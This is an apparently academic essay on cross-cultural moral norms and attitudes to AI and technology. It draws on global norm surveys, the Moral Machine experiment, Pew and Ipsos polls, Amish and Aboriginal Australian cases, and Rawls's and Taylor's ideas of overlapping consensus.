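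The ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. In *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), an account from his university, MDU, Kimmo Eriksson gives the example of listening to music on headphones, which people all over the world consider inappropriate at a funeral but fine while walking down the street.

The researchers also asked whether someone who disapproved of each behaviour would object that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate or that it made no sense. They split the societies into a more individualistic and a less individualistic half and compared the answers. People in both halves saw much the same problems in each behaviour, with correlations of 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense, where 1 would be a perfect match.

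Societies differ in how much weight they give to different moral concerns. Eriksson and colleagues measured this with dilemmas, such as what is right when someone must either cause a person pain or be disloyal to their kin. Average scores ranged from Ethiopia, where people gave the most weight to loyalty, authority and purity, to Sweden, where they gave the most weight to protecting individuals. Societies that scored closer to Sweden had more permissive norms overall and were especially tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but they were stricter about inconsiderate behaviour.

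The participants were 27 years old on average and more than half were students, so they do not represent their countries, although their answers to some moral questions correlated strongly with those of representative samples. A more serious problem is that local ethics rules led researchers to drop kissing from the survey in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait, so evidence is missing where it might have shown the largest differences. Agreement is also easier to find on everyday behavior, such as reading a newspaper at the cinema, than on contested moral issues such as abortion.

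### Values that have moved apart

Eriksson and colleagues compared ratings of behavior in 22 societies with ratings from about twenty years earlier and found small changes, mostly in the same direction across societies. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22, and arguing less acceptable in most. Norms on more contested matters have changed differently.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. For each of the 40 questions about values that appeared in every round, they converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and measured how widely the averages were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, puts the overall increase at 28%.

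The increase was much larger for some questions: 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for euthanasia, and 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in children. Between each country's first survey and the most recent round, the share of people who named obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Countries' values can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and 2020, income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. Jackson and Medvedev found this pattern more widely. Rich Western countries moved quickly towards what they call emancipative values, which put the individual's freedom ahead of obedience to the group, while averages in Asia and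 Africa stayed about the same.

The divergence also appeared when the researchers compared the same 33 countries across three decades, so it was not only a result of more countries joining the survey. Most of it had happened by the 2000s, and they found no significant increase after that. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike. The 40 questions are also not a fair sample of everything people value. Talhelm points out that some behaviour closely tied to money has changed in a similar way almost everywhere, with birth rates falling and divorce rising as countries modernise. The survey therefore shows divergence on a group of questions about personal freedom and obedience, not in values generally. This happened mostly because one group of countries changed faster than the rest.

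### Forty million choices about a car

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to a website whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not save everyone. They collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?* reports that the strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old. Edmond Awad described these preferences as universal to some degree, but said their strength varied between countries. The researchers sorted countries into three clusters. People in the "eastern" cluster, which includes many Asian countries, showed a weaker preference for saving the young. The differences between clusters were related to the countries' institutions and to older cultural traits.

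The 40 million decisions came from people who chose to take part. Older people who rarely go online are probably missing, and their views on whether a car should spare the young first may well differ. Collecting more decisions the same way would not correct this. The study also assumed that self-driving cars would be on the roads, so the answers show how people think the cars should behave, not whether they want them there. Still, unlike ethnographic descriptions, the study forced participants to give something up with each choice, and their choices revealed differences of degree between countries.

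### Priority, scope and application

People who agree that a kind of act is good can still disagree about how much it counts when it conflicts with something else they value (its priority), who is owed it (its scope), or which acts and things it covers (its application). Respect for property, which Curry and colleagues found in more societies than any other value, illustrates all three kinds of disagreement.

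Curry and colleagues read the Chuuk exception as a difference in priority, with admiration for boldness outranking a respect for property that the Chuuk otherwise approved of. The same kind of disagreement can arise within one tradition. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' article, David Wong recalls that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness instead of his father when the two conflict. Both can think that stealing sheep is wrong and differ only on how much the theft matters compared with what a son owes his father.

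The codebook for the 60 societies includes an example of scope, defining respect for property partly as not stealing "from your group at least". A people who punished the theft of a neighbour's goat but celebrated stealing one from another group would count as respecting property, as would a people who thought it wrong to steal from anyone.

Curry and colleagues noticed that cultures varied considerably in what people could own, including land, movable goods and other people. A slaveholder and an abolitionist can both say that we should respect other people's property, but disagree about whether a human being can be property.

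Scope and application are sometimes hard to tell apart. If only men may own land, a widow who loses her field may fall outside the protection of the norm against theft, or the field may not count as hers. Changing one feature of a case at a time usually helps to show where the difference lies. Suppose someone takes a tool from a neighbour. If a respondent's verdict changes when the owner is a stranger, the respondent limits the norm's scope. If it changes when the thing taken is a patch of unfenced land, the difference is in how the respondent applies the norm. If it changes when the taker needs the tool to rescue a child, the respondent is giving another value priority.

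The findings about obedience are compatible. Curry and colleagues found approval of deference to superiors, including parents, wherever they found any judgement about it. Jackson and Medvedev found that far more Pakistanis than Australians name obedience as an important quality in a child. An Australian who leaves obedience off the list may simply care more about independence, without thinking obedience bad. Similarly, the people Blackhall and colleagues surveyed may agree that doctors should be honest but disagree about whether doctors owe bad news to the patient or to her family.

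Explaining disagreement this way is risky, because almost any disagreement can be redescribed as agreement on a value with a different priority, scope or application. A king who recognises nobody's property but his own could claim to respect property with a narrow scope. At some point, a value that protects so little is no longer the one his subjects have in mind. That point is not exact, but anyone who claims that a value is shared should be able to say which differences in priority, scope or application would be too large for it to count as shared.

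### From approval to a shared principle

Even if people everywhere approve of X, X may not be a shared principle. A principle is supposed to guide people in cases where they might otherwise disagree, and approval of X may not give them that guidance.

Part of the problem is that the categories are so broad. Under "reciprocity", Curry and colleagues counted both seeking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise. A society that demands that a killing be avenged with another and one that asks the victim's family to accept an apology would both count as approving of reciprocity. Yet societies differ on revenge. In earlier research that Curry and colleagues cite, vengeance by a victim's kin was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral duty in only 38. The "fairness" category likewise includes both equal shares and shares in proportion to effort. In an experiment that the psychologists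 Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe in their comment on the article, one player did three times as much work as the other before the two divided the earnings. Both wanted fairness, but they disagreed about how to divide the money. The player who had done more thought a proportional split fairer, and the other thought an equal split fairer.

Curry and colleagues accept that narrower categories would have produced lower numbers, and their coding shows that the broad ones also needed considerable interpretation. Two of the researchers coded all the paragraphs and passed the relevant ones to a third person who did not know the hypothesis. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the two sets of codes before discussion was good for property, at 0.75, but only 0.14 for fairness. The coders disagreed mainly about whether a value was present in a paragraph, and never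 about whether the people described approved or disapproved of it. The main result is therefore fairly safe, but it is less certain exactly what people approved of.

Translating moral terms also involves interpretation. The evidence for fairness includes the Kapauku idea of *uta-uta*, or "half-half", which the ethnographer thought came very close to what he called equity. He may have been right, but we would need to know where *uta-uta* and equity differ before writing a principle for both peoples. Questionnaires have a similar problem, since people in two countries may understand the same question differently. Eriksson and colleagues tested for this and found that their dilemmas had the same basic structure across societies, but that some individual questions were biased. They advise caution in comparing scores between societies.

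Averages can also suggest agreement that hardly anyone shares. If half a country's people rate divorce at 0 and the other half at 1, the country's average is 0.5, which describes none of them but may be close to the world average. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with more internal disagreement, such as India and South Africa, tend to look more like the rest of the world. A procedure that started from national averages could therefore report common ground between India and its neighbours that many Indians would not recognise. It might also miss groups that the survey reaches poorly, such as indigenous peoples. Talhelm warns against the related mistake of reading the *Analects* and deciding that there is no need to ask people in China what they think now.

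Even with perfect translation and no variation within countries, approval of the seven values would leave most conflicts unresolved. Suppose that each option either honours or violates each value, and that everyone agrees honouring a value is better than violating it, other things being equal. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible options, which make 8,128 pairs. The agreement settles a pair only if one option honours every value the other does and at least one more. For each value, either both options honour it, neither does, or only the better one does. That gives 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. The two options are identical in 128 of these, so the agreement settles 2,059 of the 8,128 pairs.

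Universal approval of all seven values would therefore settle about 25% of the pairs. In the other 75%, each option upholds a value that the other violates, so people who approve of all seven can still disagree about which option is better. The 25% figure is only an illustration, because real choices are not spread evenly over these pairs. It is probably too high, since people rarely argue when one option is better in every way.

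Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies settle such conflicts because they recorded only whether approval was present. They did find 18 further passages in which two of the seven values conflicted, half of them involving family and group. They had the impression that societies ranked the values differently. Family seemed to come before the group in some places and after it in others, and the duty of revenge was overwhelming in some societies but gave way to keeping the peace in others.

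## How relations to technology differ across cultures

The Moral Machine experiment assumed that self-driving cars would be used, but people who rank the same values in the same order could still disagree about what such cars are for or whether they want them on their roads. Communities differ in their relation to technology, which covers their views on what a technology is for, what kind of thing a machine is, how people may use it, who may know what it stores, whether to adopt it, and how much good or harm to expect from it.

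### Control and connection

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) draws on two models of the self from cultural psychology. In the independent model, a person stands apart from their surroundings and acts on them. In the interdependent model, a person belongs with other people, places and objects and adjusts to them. Earlier research had linked the independent model to European Americans, the interdependent model to people in China, and a mixture of the two to African Americans. Ge and colleagues predicted that people would apply the same models to machines, so some would want to control AI and others would want a connection with it.

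In a first test of the premise, 373 people chose their ideal from seven pictures of a person and an environment joined by arrows of different sizes. The pictures ran from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). The average choice was 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese respondents.

In the main survey, 348 people each read about one imagined system, such as one that runs a home, helps people learn or monitors endangered animals. They rated how important it was for people to control the system and to feel connected to it. They then chose one description of an ideal AI from each of nine pairs, three of which appear in the table.

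| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Wanted AI to have feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Wanted AI to have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Wanted AI to need care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |

The cultural groups differed least over control. A respondent's cultural group accounted for 5% of the variation in answers about control, compared with 17% for connection and 33% for the nine choices combined. Chinese respondents' average score for control was well above the middle of the scale, so on average they wanted control as well as connection. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen European American respondent would care more about control than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent only about 65% of the time.

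The samples were also small and unlike each other. The Chinese respondents were younger, 70% of them were men, and they placed themselves higher on their country's income ladder. The differences in answers remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but the researchers could not adjust for other factors, such as what respondents had heard about AI from governments and companies. The questions were about an ideal, and the researchers don't know whether the answers predict behaviour. For example, someone who likes the idea of a machine that needs care may feel differently after looking after one.

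### What kind of thing a machine is

People may want different things from a machine because they disagree about what it is. Ge and colleagues describe *Sayonara*, a 2015 Japanese film in which a robot reads poems to a dying woman after a nuclear disaster. They report that American audiences were astonished by robots more sensitive than the people around them, and quote Kohei Ogawa as saying that in Japan "we can always see a deity inside an object". Writers who explain the difference this way often cite Shinto, in which spirits can inhabit rocks, trees and manufactured things.

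Critics reply that such accounts treat one strand of a country's culture as its national character. In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson describes how Japanese government and industry have promoted household robots together with a conservative picture of family life. Some attitudes that seem to come from ancient religion may therefore be partly a result of recent policy. Americans also form attachments to machines. Ge and colleagues themselves mention a funeral that people at NASA held for a Mars rover.

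Opinion surveys give the stereotype little support either. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. In Japan, 16% of adults were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, 28% were more concerned than excited, and 55% felt both equally. The figures for Germany were 17%, 29% and 53%. If Japanese attitudes to intelligent machines were distinctively warm, we would expect a larger gap. However, the survey asked about AI in general, not robots or spirits, so Japanese and German respondents may still think of a humanoid robot differently.

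Some Indigenous writers have asked whether AI could be kin. In the essay *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, in which people can have relatives who are not human. Kinship in this sense involves duties in both directions, including duties to the materials used to make the machine. The essay is a proposal by four scholars and artists, not a report of what most Hawaiian, Cree or Lakota people believe about chatbots.

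The proposal still makes a practical difference. "An AI system should always do what its owner tells it" sounds like common sense to someone who regards the system as an appliance, but it may sound like a rule for keeping a servant to someone who regards the system as a possible relative. These two people could agree completely about how to treat appliances and relatives, and disagree only about which a machine resembles.

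### Who may know what

In the late 1990s, Andrew Turk and Kathryn Trees worked with the Ngaluma, Injibandi and Banjima people in Roebourne, a town in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, on a multimedia computer system to collect, store and present the community's heritage. The town's Aboriginal name is Ieramugadu. *Community, participation and cultural heritage* (Trees and Turk, 1998) gives its population as about 1,600, of whom 95% were Indigenous.

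Ess (2020), in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, reports from Turk and Trees's account that the system's Western designers took openness and equal access as their defaults, which conflicted with the community's own rules about knowledge. Some knowledge was secret, whether someone could hold it depended on who they were, and people were not supposed to speak the names of the dead.

These rules are hard to add to an existing database. A password system can separate members from outsiders, but the designers would also have to separate members from one another, according to standing that a computer cannot observe. Under the rule about names, a recording that is permitted today may break the rule tomorrow if a person named in it dies. A search engine would also break the rule if it autocompleted a dead person's name.

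In *Culture and participation in development of CMC*, Turk and Trees (1998) argue for involving users heavily in the design, partly because the designers had their own culture and attitudes to technology. In *Appropriate computer-mediated communication*, they describe looking for ways to protect secret and sacred information within the system. The community was therefore helping to shape a computer archive on its own terms rather than rejecting computers.

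The family in the clinic also disagrees about who may know what, because the son wants to hear his mother's diagnosis before she does. But that disagreement is about a single piece of news, which he and his mother can argue about. In Roebourne, the rules cover whole classes of knowledge, and a designer who has never heard of them may break them just by building an archive in the usual way.

### Whether to have it at all

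The Old Order Amish, a Christian group in North America, deliberately choose which devices to accept. Each local church district has an *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules for daily life, which baptised members normally reaffirm twice a year, before communion. The sociologist Donald Kraybill explains in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* that the Amish judge a device mainly by what it would do to the community.

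The Amish refuse particular forms of ownership and access rather than technology in general, so their rules can look inconsistent to outsiders. Many districts have allowed members to share a telephone in a small shed but not to have one in the house, where it might interrupt family life and replace visits. Many also let members ride in a hired car but not own one, since families with cars could easily live and work far apart. The Amish give reasons for these refusals and make them after seeing how their neighbours live with the device. Rules differ between districts and change over time.

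Ess gives an example that seems even clearer, but his source describes something different. He cites a 2000 paper by Trevor Sofield for the claim that "the Solomon Islands' Kiribati people" rejected internet access altogether because Western designers' assumptions about knowledge and reality conflicted with their own.

Sofield's *Outside the net* is about the Republic of Kiribati, a separate country from Solomon Islands. According to the abstract of the journal version, the country was not actively pursuing information technology "or indeed at all". Sofield suggests that this resulted from a conservative culture combined with a paternalistic form of government, and he writes of "barriers" to uptake. People facing such barriers may have wanted the internet, and the abstract doesn't mention a community that considered it and turned it down.

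Differences in technology use also have less philosophical explanations. In Discourse Media's *Hold the line*, a journalist who visited Kiribati's capital cites a study that found 63% of the country's people had no electricity, and reports that poor access to power limited phone calls and email. A few people may also make decisions for everyone. *ICT for Social and Cultural Capital in Pacific Island Communities* notes that new technology enters an existing social hierarchy, and that women and rural people gain least because they lack access. A fisherman without a computer may have rejected the internet, may never have had the chance to use it, or may live under officials who never made it a priority.

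To call something a refusal, we need some evidence that people could have had the technology, knew roughly what it was, and decided against it. The Amish case meets this standard fairly well, although individual members may disagree with their district's decision. Judging by Sofield's abstract, the Kiribati case does not meet it.

### Excitement, worry and trust

Pew asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It put the question to 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States between January and April 2025, and to 5,023 American adults in June.

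Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. The share who were more excited was at most 30% in every country.

Figures from Ipsos, a commercial polling company, look much more positive. Its report *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covers 30 countries, found that on average 52% of people were excited about products and services that use AI, while 53% said that AI made them nervous. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in March and April 2025, so the two polls ran at about the same time.

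Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The Ipsos percentages add up to more than 100, so some people must have reported both excitement and nervousness. Pew had such people say which feeling was stronger or that they were equally concerned and excited. Ipsos also asked about a "product or service", which suggests something people might choose to buy, while Pew asked about "increased use in daily life", which may happen to them whether they like it or not.

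Regional results also vary between polls. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds people in Asia and Latin America more likely than average to be excited about AI products and to expect more benefits than drawbacks. Yet in Pew's survey, Brazil was one of the five most concerned countries, and a smaller share of people were mainly excited in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico than in the median country. The polls used different questions and samples about a year apart, so both may be accurate, but a designer should not rely on the claim that Latin Americans are optimistic about AI.

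In India, 19% of the people Pew surveyed were more concerned than excited about AI, 16% were more excited and 39% felt both equally. About a quarter chose none of these answers. Only 46% of Indians had heard even a little about AI. Pew interviewed people face to face in India and nine other countries. Online polls would miss many people who rarely use the internet, and these people may also have the least settled views on AI.

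Trust in regulators varies more across countries than excitement about AI does. In India, 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to do so, 37% the United States and 27% China. Poushter and colleagues found that people's general opinion of each power was closely related to whether they trusted it to regulate AI. Similarly, Greeks' low trust in their own country on AI may reflect a general distrust of their government.

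### Culture or circumstances

When people in two countries relate to technology differently, the cause may be culture, but it may also be wealth, how much people know about AI, or how their governments behave. These other causes are easy to overlook, especially for someone who already has a theory about both cultures.

Across Pew's 25 countries, the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose with income per head (a correlation of 0.81). Awareness was much less closely related to the share who were mainly concerned about AI (a correlation of about 0.36, calculated from the published percentages). Japan and the United States had similar levels of awareness, at 53% and 47%, but 28% of Japanese and 50% of Americans were mainly concerned.

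Concern about AI was slightly higher in countries where people were more aware of it. Within countries, however, people with more education and those who were online almost constantly were generally both more aware of AI and more positive about it. Informing people about AI might therefore raise their enthusiasm, lower it or leave it unchanged, and we cannot tell which from the country averages.

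Excitement about AI can differ more between age groups within a country than between countries. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited about AI, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. That 31-point gap is larger than the 20-point gap between the countries with the highest and lowest shares of mainly excited adults, Israel (29%) and Canada (9%).

Values vary within a country too. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students on an online computing degree in 2021. They measured individualism, support for equality between groups, general aversion to risk, and scepticism about technology, and found that all four helped to explain attitudes to AI. Expecting to benefit from AI made people more likely to support its use, but not its regulation.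 They assumed in their statistical model that values shape attitudes to AI and not the reverse. This is reasonable for 2021, when few people had thought much about AI, but the survey could not test it.

Ipsos offers an economic explanation, that excitement about AI seems to go with people's economic outlook. Economic outlook is also hard to separate from culture, because people who expect to become richer may welcome new machines whatever their traditions. The Chinese respondents in the survey by Ge and colleagues had lived through decades of rapid growth. A better test would compare people who share much of a tradition but live under different governments and in different economies, for example in China, Taiwan and Singapore. If their answers differed as much as those of the Chinese and European American respondents, a theory based on cultural models of the self would be much less convincing.

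The available evidence indicates that people in different countries differ in what they expect and want from AI. Culture is probably one reason, but nobody has yet shown how much of the difference it explains.

### Whether tools are neutral

The philosopher Yuk Hui argues that culture shapes what technology is, as well as people's attitudes to it. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he introduces the word *cosmotechnics* for how technical activities unite a view of the cosmos with a view of morality. On his account, there have been several cosmotechnics, each belonging to a different view of how the world is ordered and how people should live in it, rather than a single technology that some peoples developed further than others.

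One of Hui's examples is a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a classic Daoist text. A butcher has used the same knife for nineteen years, and it is still sharp because he guides it through the natural gaps in the ox instead of hacking at bone. Hui reads the story as showing a view of technique in which skill means following the *dao*, the way of things, so someone who learns to cut well also learns how to live.

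The usual reply is instrumentalism, the view that tools are neutral and only their users have values. The butcher's knife would cut just as well for someone who had never heard of the *dao*, and a phone works by the same physics in Kyoto and Lagos. People outside the West have held this view too. Chinese reformers in the late nineteenth century wanted to keep Chinese learning as the foundation and adopt Western learning for practical use. This assumes that a country can import machines without the outlook behind them, a separation that Hui thinks failed.

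Ess also rejects the idea that technologies are "just tools", and the archive in Roebourne supports him. A database that is open by default makes one set of rules about knowledge easy to follow and another very difficult, even if the programmer had no view on either. Osoba (2020), in *Technocultural Pluralism*, likewise argues that culture, especially its attitude to privacy, affects how AI technologies develop.

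But some of Ess's own evidence supports the instrumentalist view. He cites research by Deborah Wheeler on young people in Kuwait, where a taboo discouraged unmarried men and women from talking without a chaperone. They talked extensively in chatrooms anyway, and some of these conversations led to love marriages. Wheeler also found that young people in the region rejected other things they associated with the West, such as pornography. They chose what to take from the internet, as one would expect if users were in charge. But the technology's design also mattered, because they could hardly have had those conversations without a medium that offered privacy and anonymity.

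The two sides are partly talking about different things. Instrumentalists are right that a device physically works the same way whatever anyone's cosmology, but its design may still make some ways of life easier than others. The Amish seem to accept both points, since they use the same telephone as everyone else but think it affects a family differently when it hangs in the kitchen.

Hui's stronger claim, that technology always belongs to a cosmic and moral order, is harder to assess. Engineers with very different beliefs about the cosmos work on the same chips, and it isn't obvious which order the chips belong to. He could reply that they belong to the modern order, in which nature is a stock of resources, and that the engineers take part in it through their work, whatever they believe. That is possible, but if any use of a device can count as taking part in the order behind it, it is hard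 to say what evidence would count against the theory. The weaker claim is enough for a search for shared values. If designs make some ways of life harder, people can have moral reasons to reject a design, or a whole technology, even when they don't object to how anyone intends to use it.

### Asking people who would refuse

This creates a special difficulty for any procedure that asks people from many cultures which principles a technology should follow.

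1. The procedure asks which principles the technology should follow.
2. An answer to that question says how the technology should behave once people have it.
3. A community that would refuse the technology thinks that it should not have it.
4. No statement about how the technology should behave expresses that view.
5. So the community cannot state its view by answering the question.

Premise 1 describes a common practice. Awad and colleagues asked how self-driving cars should behave, and Ge and colleagues asked about an ideal AI. Suppose an Amish bishop had filled in Ge and colleagues' questionnaire about an AI for education. He might have marked control as extremely important and connection as not important at all, and chosen the less active AI in all nine pairs. The researchers would have recorded a strong preference for control over AI, even though he wanted a school without AI.

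Premise 4 is the easiest to attack, because some refusals can be written as rules for how a machine should behave. "The assistant should decline all requests from people in this district" is such a rule, and it comes close to refusal. Partial refusals fit this form well. For example, a community that wants no machine to give medical advice can ask for a principle against it. But many refusals are norms for people. "Do not keep a telephone in the house" is a rule for families, and no change to the telephone would satisfy it. A community may also object to the power station that a data centre needs, or fear that once its neighbours use a device, employers and schools will expect everyone to have one. A machine that declines every request does not resolve those objections. Premise 4 is therefore false for some refusals and true for others, including much of what the Amish care about.

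Another reply is that people who would refuse a technology can still answer conditionally. A pacifist can oppose all wars and still support rules that protect prisoners of war. Similarly, the bishop could say, "We do not want this, but if it comes anyway, it should never pretend to be a person." Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies when people have already broken a more important norm. Such answers are consistent and often useful, but they can mislead when recorded only in part. If the organisers keep only "it should never pretend to be a person", their report will make the bishop appear to support AI that meets this condition.

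The shared ranking described earlier shows the effect. Suppose a village health worker and an elder are considering the clinic assistant. The health worker's first choice is an assistant that asks the patient beforehand whom to tell, followed by no assistant, and then one that tells the family first. The elder would prefer no assistant, but he also ranks one that asks the patient above one that tells the family first.

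If the organisers offer only the two assistants, the health worker and the elder both prefer the one that asks the patient. When the organisers add "no assistant" as an option, both still prefer asking the patient to telling the family first, and both would rather have no assistant than one that tells the family first. But they disagree about whether to have the assistant that asks. The first result was accurate, but it would be wrong to take it as the village's consent to that assistant.

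Organisers can sometimes defend asking only the narrower question. A parliament may already have decided to allow a technology and given a separate body the job of writing rules for it, and that body doesn't need to reopen the decision at every meeting. This defence works only if the people affected had a say in the earlier decision. A company that sells one assistant to clinics in many countries may never have asked them.

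Adding "none" to the list of options is easy, and an agreement could also give communities a protected way to opt out. But some people will refuse to take part in the discussion because they suspect that doing so will lend support to something they oppose. Each additional party can only shrink a shared ranking or leave it unchanged, so their absence can make the agreement look larger than it is.

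## Overlapping consensus: shared norms held for different reasons

In the clinic example, the patients' advocate and the son both ranked asking the woman beforehand above telling only her, but for different reasons, which a shared ranking leaves out. Rawls thought such reasons matter a great deal, because they can affect whether an agreement lasts once one side is strong enough to do without it.

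### Agreement within one society

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked how a just society of free and equal citizens could last if they stayed deeply divided about religion, philosophy and morality. He called the views that divide them comprehensive doctrines, meaning outlooks such as Islam, Marxism or utilitarianism that cover most of what matters in life.

His answer starts from reasonable pluralism, the claim that free people who reason well will keep holding different views of the good. The evidence is complex, the concepts are vague, and people with very different lives weigh considerations differently. Disagreement therefore isn't only a product of ignorance or selfishness, and a government could end it only by force.

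Since no single doctrine can then be the basis of a free society, Rawls looks for a political conception of justice. This is a moral view that covers only a society's main institutions and does not depend on any one comprehensive doctrine. He builds it from ideas already present in the public life of a democracy, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal. *Content and Context in the Philosophy of Charles Taylor* (DeSouza, 1998) quotes Rawls comparing the conception to a "module" that fits into different doctrines.

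People then ask whether their own doctrine gives them reason to support the conception. A Christian may support freedom of religion because she thinks forced faith is worthless. A follower of Kant may support it because people should govern their own lives, and someone with no general theory may think it works better than the alternatives, all things considered. Each has a moral reason, and none has to give up that reason or accept anyone else's. If enough people can support the conception from their own doctrines or values, the result is an overlapping consensus. Rawls asks for it only among reasonable doctrines, whose followers don't want to use state power to impose them.

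Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. In his example, Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so where they tolerated each other, either side would have stopped once it had the upper hand. In an overlapping consensus, a group would keep to the shared principles even if it became dominant, which Rawls calls "stability for the right reasons".

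The two are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose two hospitals ask every patient beforehand whom to tell. One does so because the staff think patients should decide, and the other because its lawyers fear a lawsuit. Their records would look the same until the law changed. Asking people for their reasons helps only a little, since a weak group has a motive to praise whatever principle protects it.

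Rawls thought that people who at first tolerate each other reluctantly may come to value toleration when they see it work. Donnelly (2006) writes in *The Relative Universality of Human Rights* that by the middle of the seventeenth century European states began to stop fighting over religion "more out of exhaustion than conviction", and that toleration of some Christian sects gradually became the norm. A modus vivendi between cultures may therefore be well worth having, but it is an overstatement to call it a set of shared values.

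The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had a different objection. As DeSouza explains, he held that people cannot justify their views of the good life to everyone as they can claims about justice, so a conception of justice should not rest on those views. Rawls replied that his conception stands on its own but still needs the support of the various doctrines to be stable. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor sides with Rawls, because he thinks the sharp line between justice and the good life belongs to one modern Western outlook, and that a follower of Aristotle, let alone someone from another culture, need not accept it. Taylor's point also causes some trouble for Rawls, because a conception of justice that stands apart from every doctrine seems to need a similar line.

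### From citizens to peoples

The world has no shared democratic culture to draw on for the idea that citizens are free and equal, so when Rawls extended his theory to international relations in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he had to change both the parties to the agreement and what they agreed on.

The parties are peoples, roughly societies with their own governments, rather than individuals. Representatives of liberal democratic peoples first choose principles for dealing with one another, without knowing how large or powerful their own people is. Rawls then argues that what he calls decent hierarchical peoples would choose the same principles. A decent people is not aggressive and respects basic human rights. Its legal system aims at the common good, and officials consult the different groups in society, but it need not be a democracy. Rawls imagines a Muslim country, Kazanistan, where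 only Muslims can hold the highest offices but people of other religions can practise freely.

Rawls's list of human rights is short. It includes the means of subsistence, security, freedom from slavery and forced labour, some freedom of conscience, personal property, and treating like cases alike. He omits much of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including equal political rights, partly because of the list's purpose. In his view, a government that violates the rights on the list loses its claim to be left alone, and in grave cases other countries may intervene by force. Since violations can be grounds for war, the list should be shorter than a list of everything governments owe people.

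The change of parties also matters because a patient in Kazanistan is represented by her people, so the agreement between governments could be stable even if she rejected her own government's part in it. It's also less clear that the agreement is an overlapping consensus in the original sense. Rawls begins with principles that liberal peoples would choose, rather than with ideas from Islam or Confucianism, and checks whether decent peoples could accept them. Donnelly takes more from the original theory. He argues that followers of many doctrines can each endorse human rights from within their own doctrine, and he applies this to the whole Universal Declaration, a much longer list of rights than Rawls's.

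### Taylor's three levels

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain described this kind of agreement long before Rawls. In his introduction to a 1949 UNESCO collection on human rights, he wrote that he was quite certain his own way of justifying human rights was the only one firmly based on truth, but that he could still agree on practical matters with people who were just as certain of an opposing justification. On his view, people can remain certain of their own doctrine as long as they accept that others with a mistaken doctrine can reach the right practical conclusion.

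In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, Taylor (1996) applied the same idea to the world's cultures. He hoped they could agree on norms of conduct while disagreeing about why those norms were right. He thought it might never be possible to name the universal values behind the norms, but he didn't think this mattered, since a consensus needs only the norms. Jack Donnelly had proposed "human dignity" as such a value, but the Japanese legal scholar Yasuaki Onuma objected that dignity was a favourite term of the same Western philosophers who had developed human rights. Onuma preferred the pursuit of spiritual and material well-being, which Taylor suspected was too vague.

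In the published version, which appears in German in *Menschenrechte, Religion, Gewalt* (2021), Taylor separates three things:

- The norm of conduct is what everyone must do or refrain from doing, and people must be able to enforce it against governments. Taylor expects people in all cultures to condemn genocide, torture, slavery and the shooting of innocent demonstrators.
- The legal form is how a society secures the norm, for instance through courts that enforce individual rights.
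- The philosophical justification is why people think the norm is right.

He then asks how far the legal form and the justification can vary while the norm stays the same. His two main examples come from Thailand.

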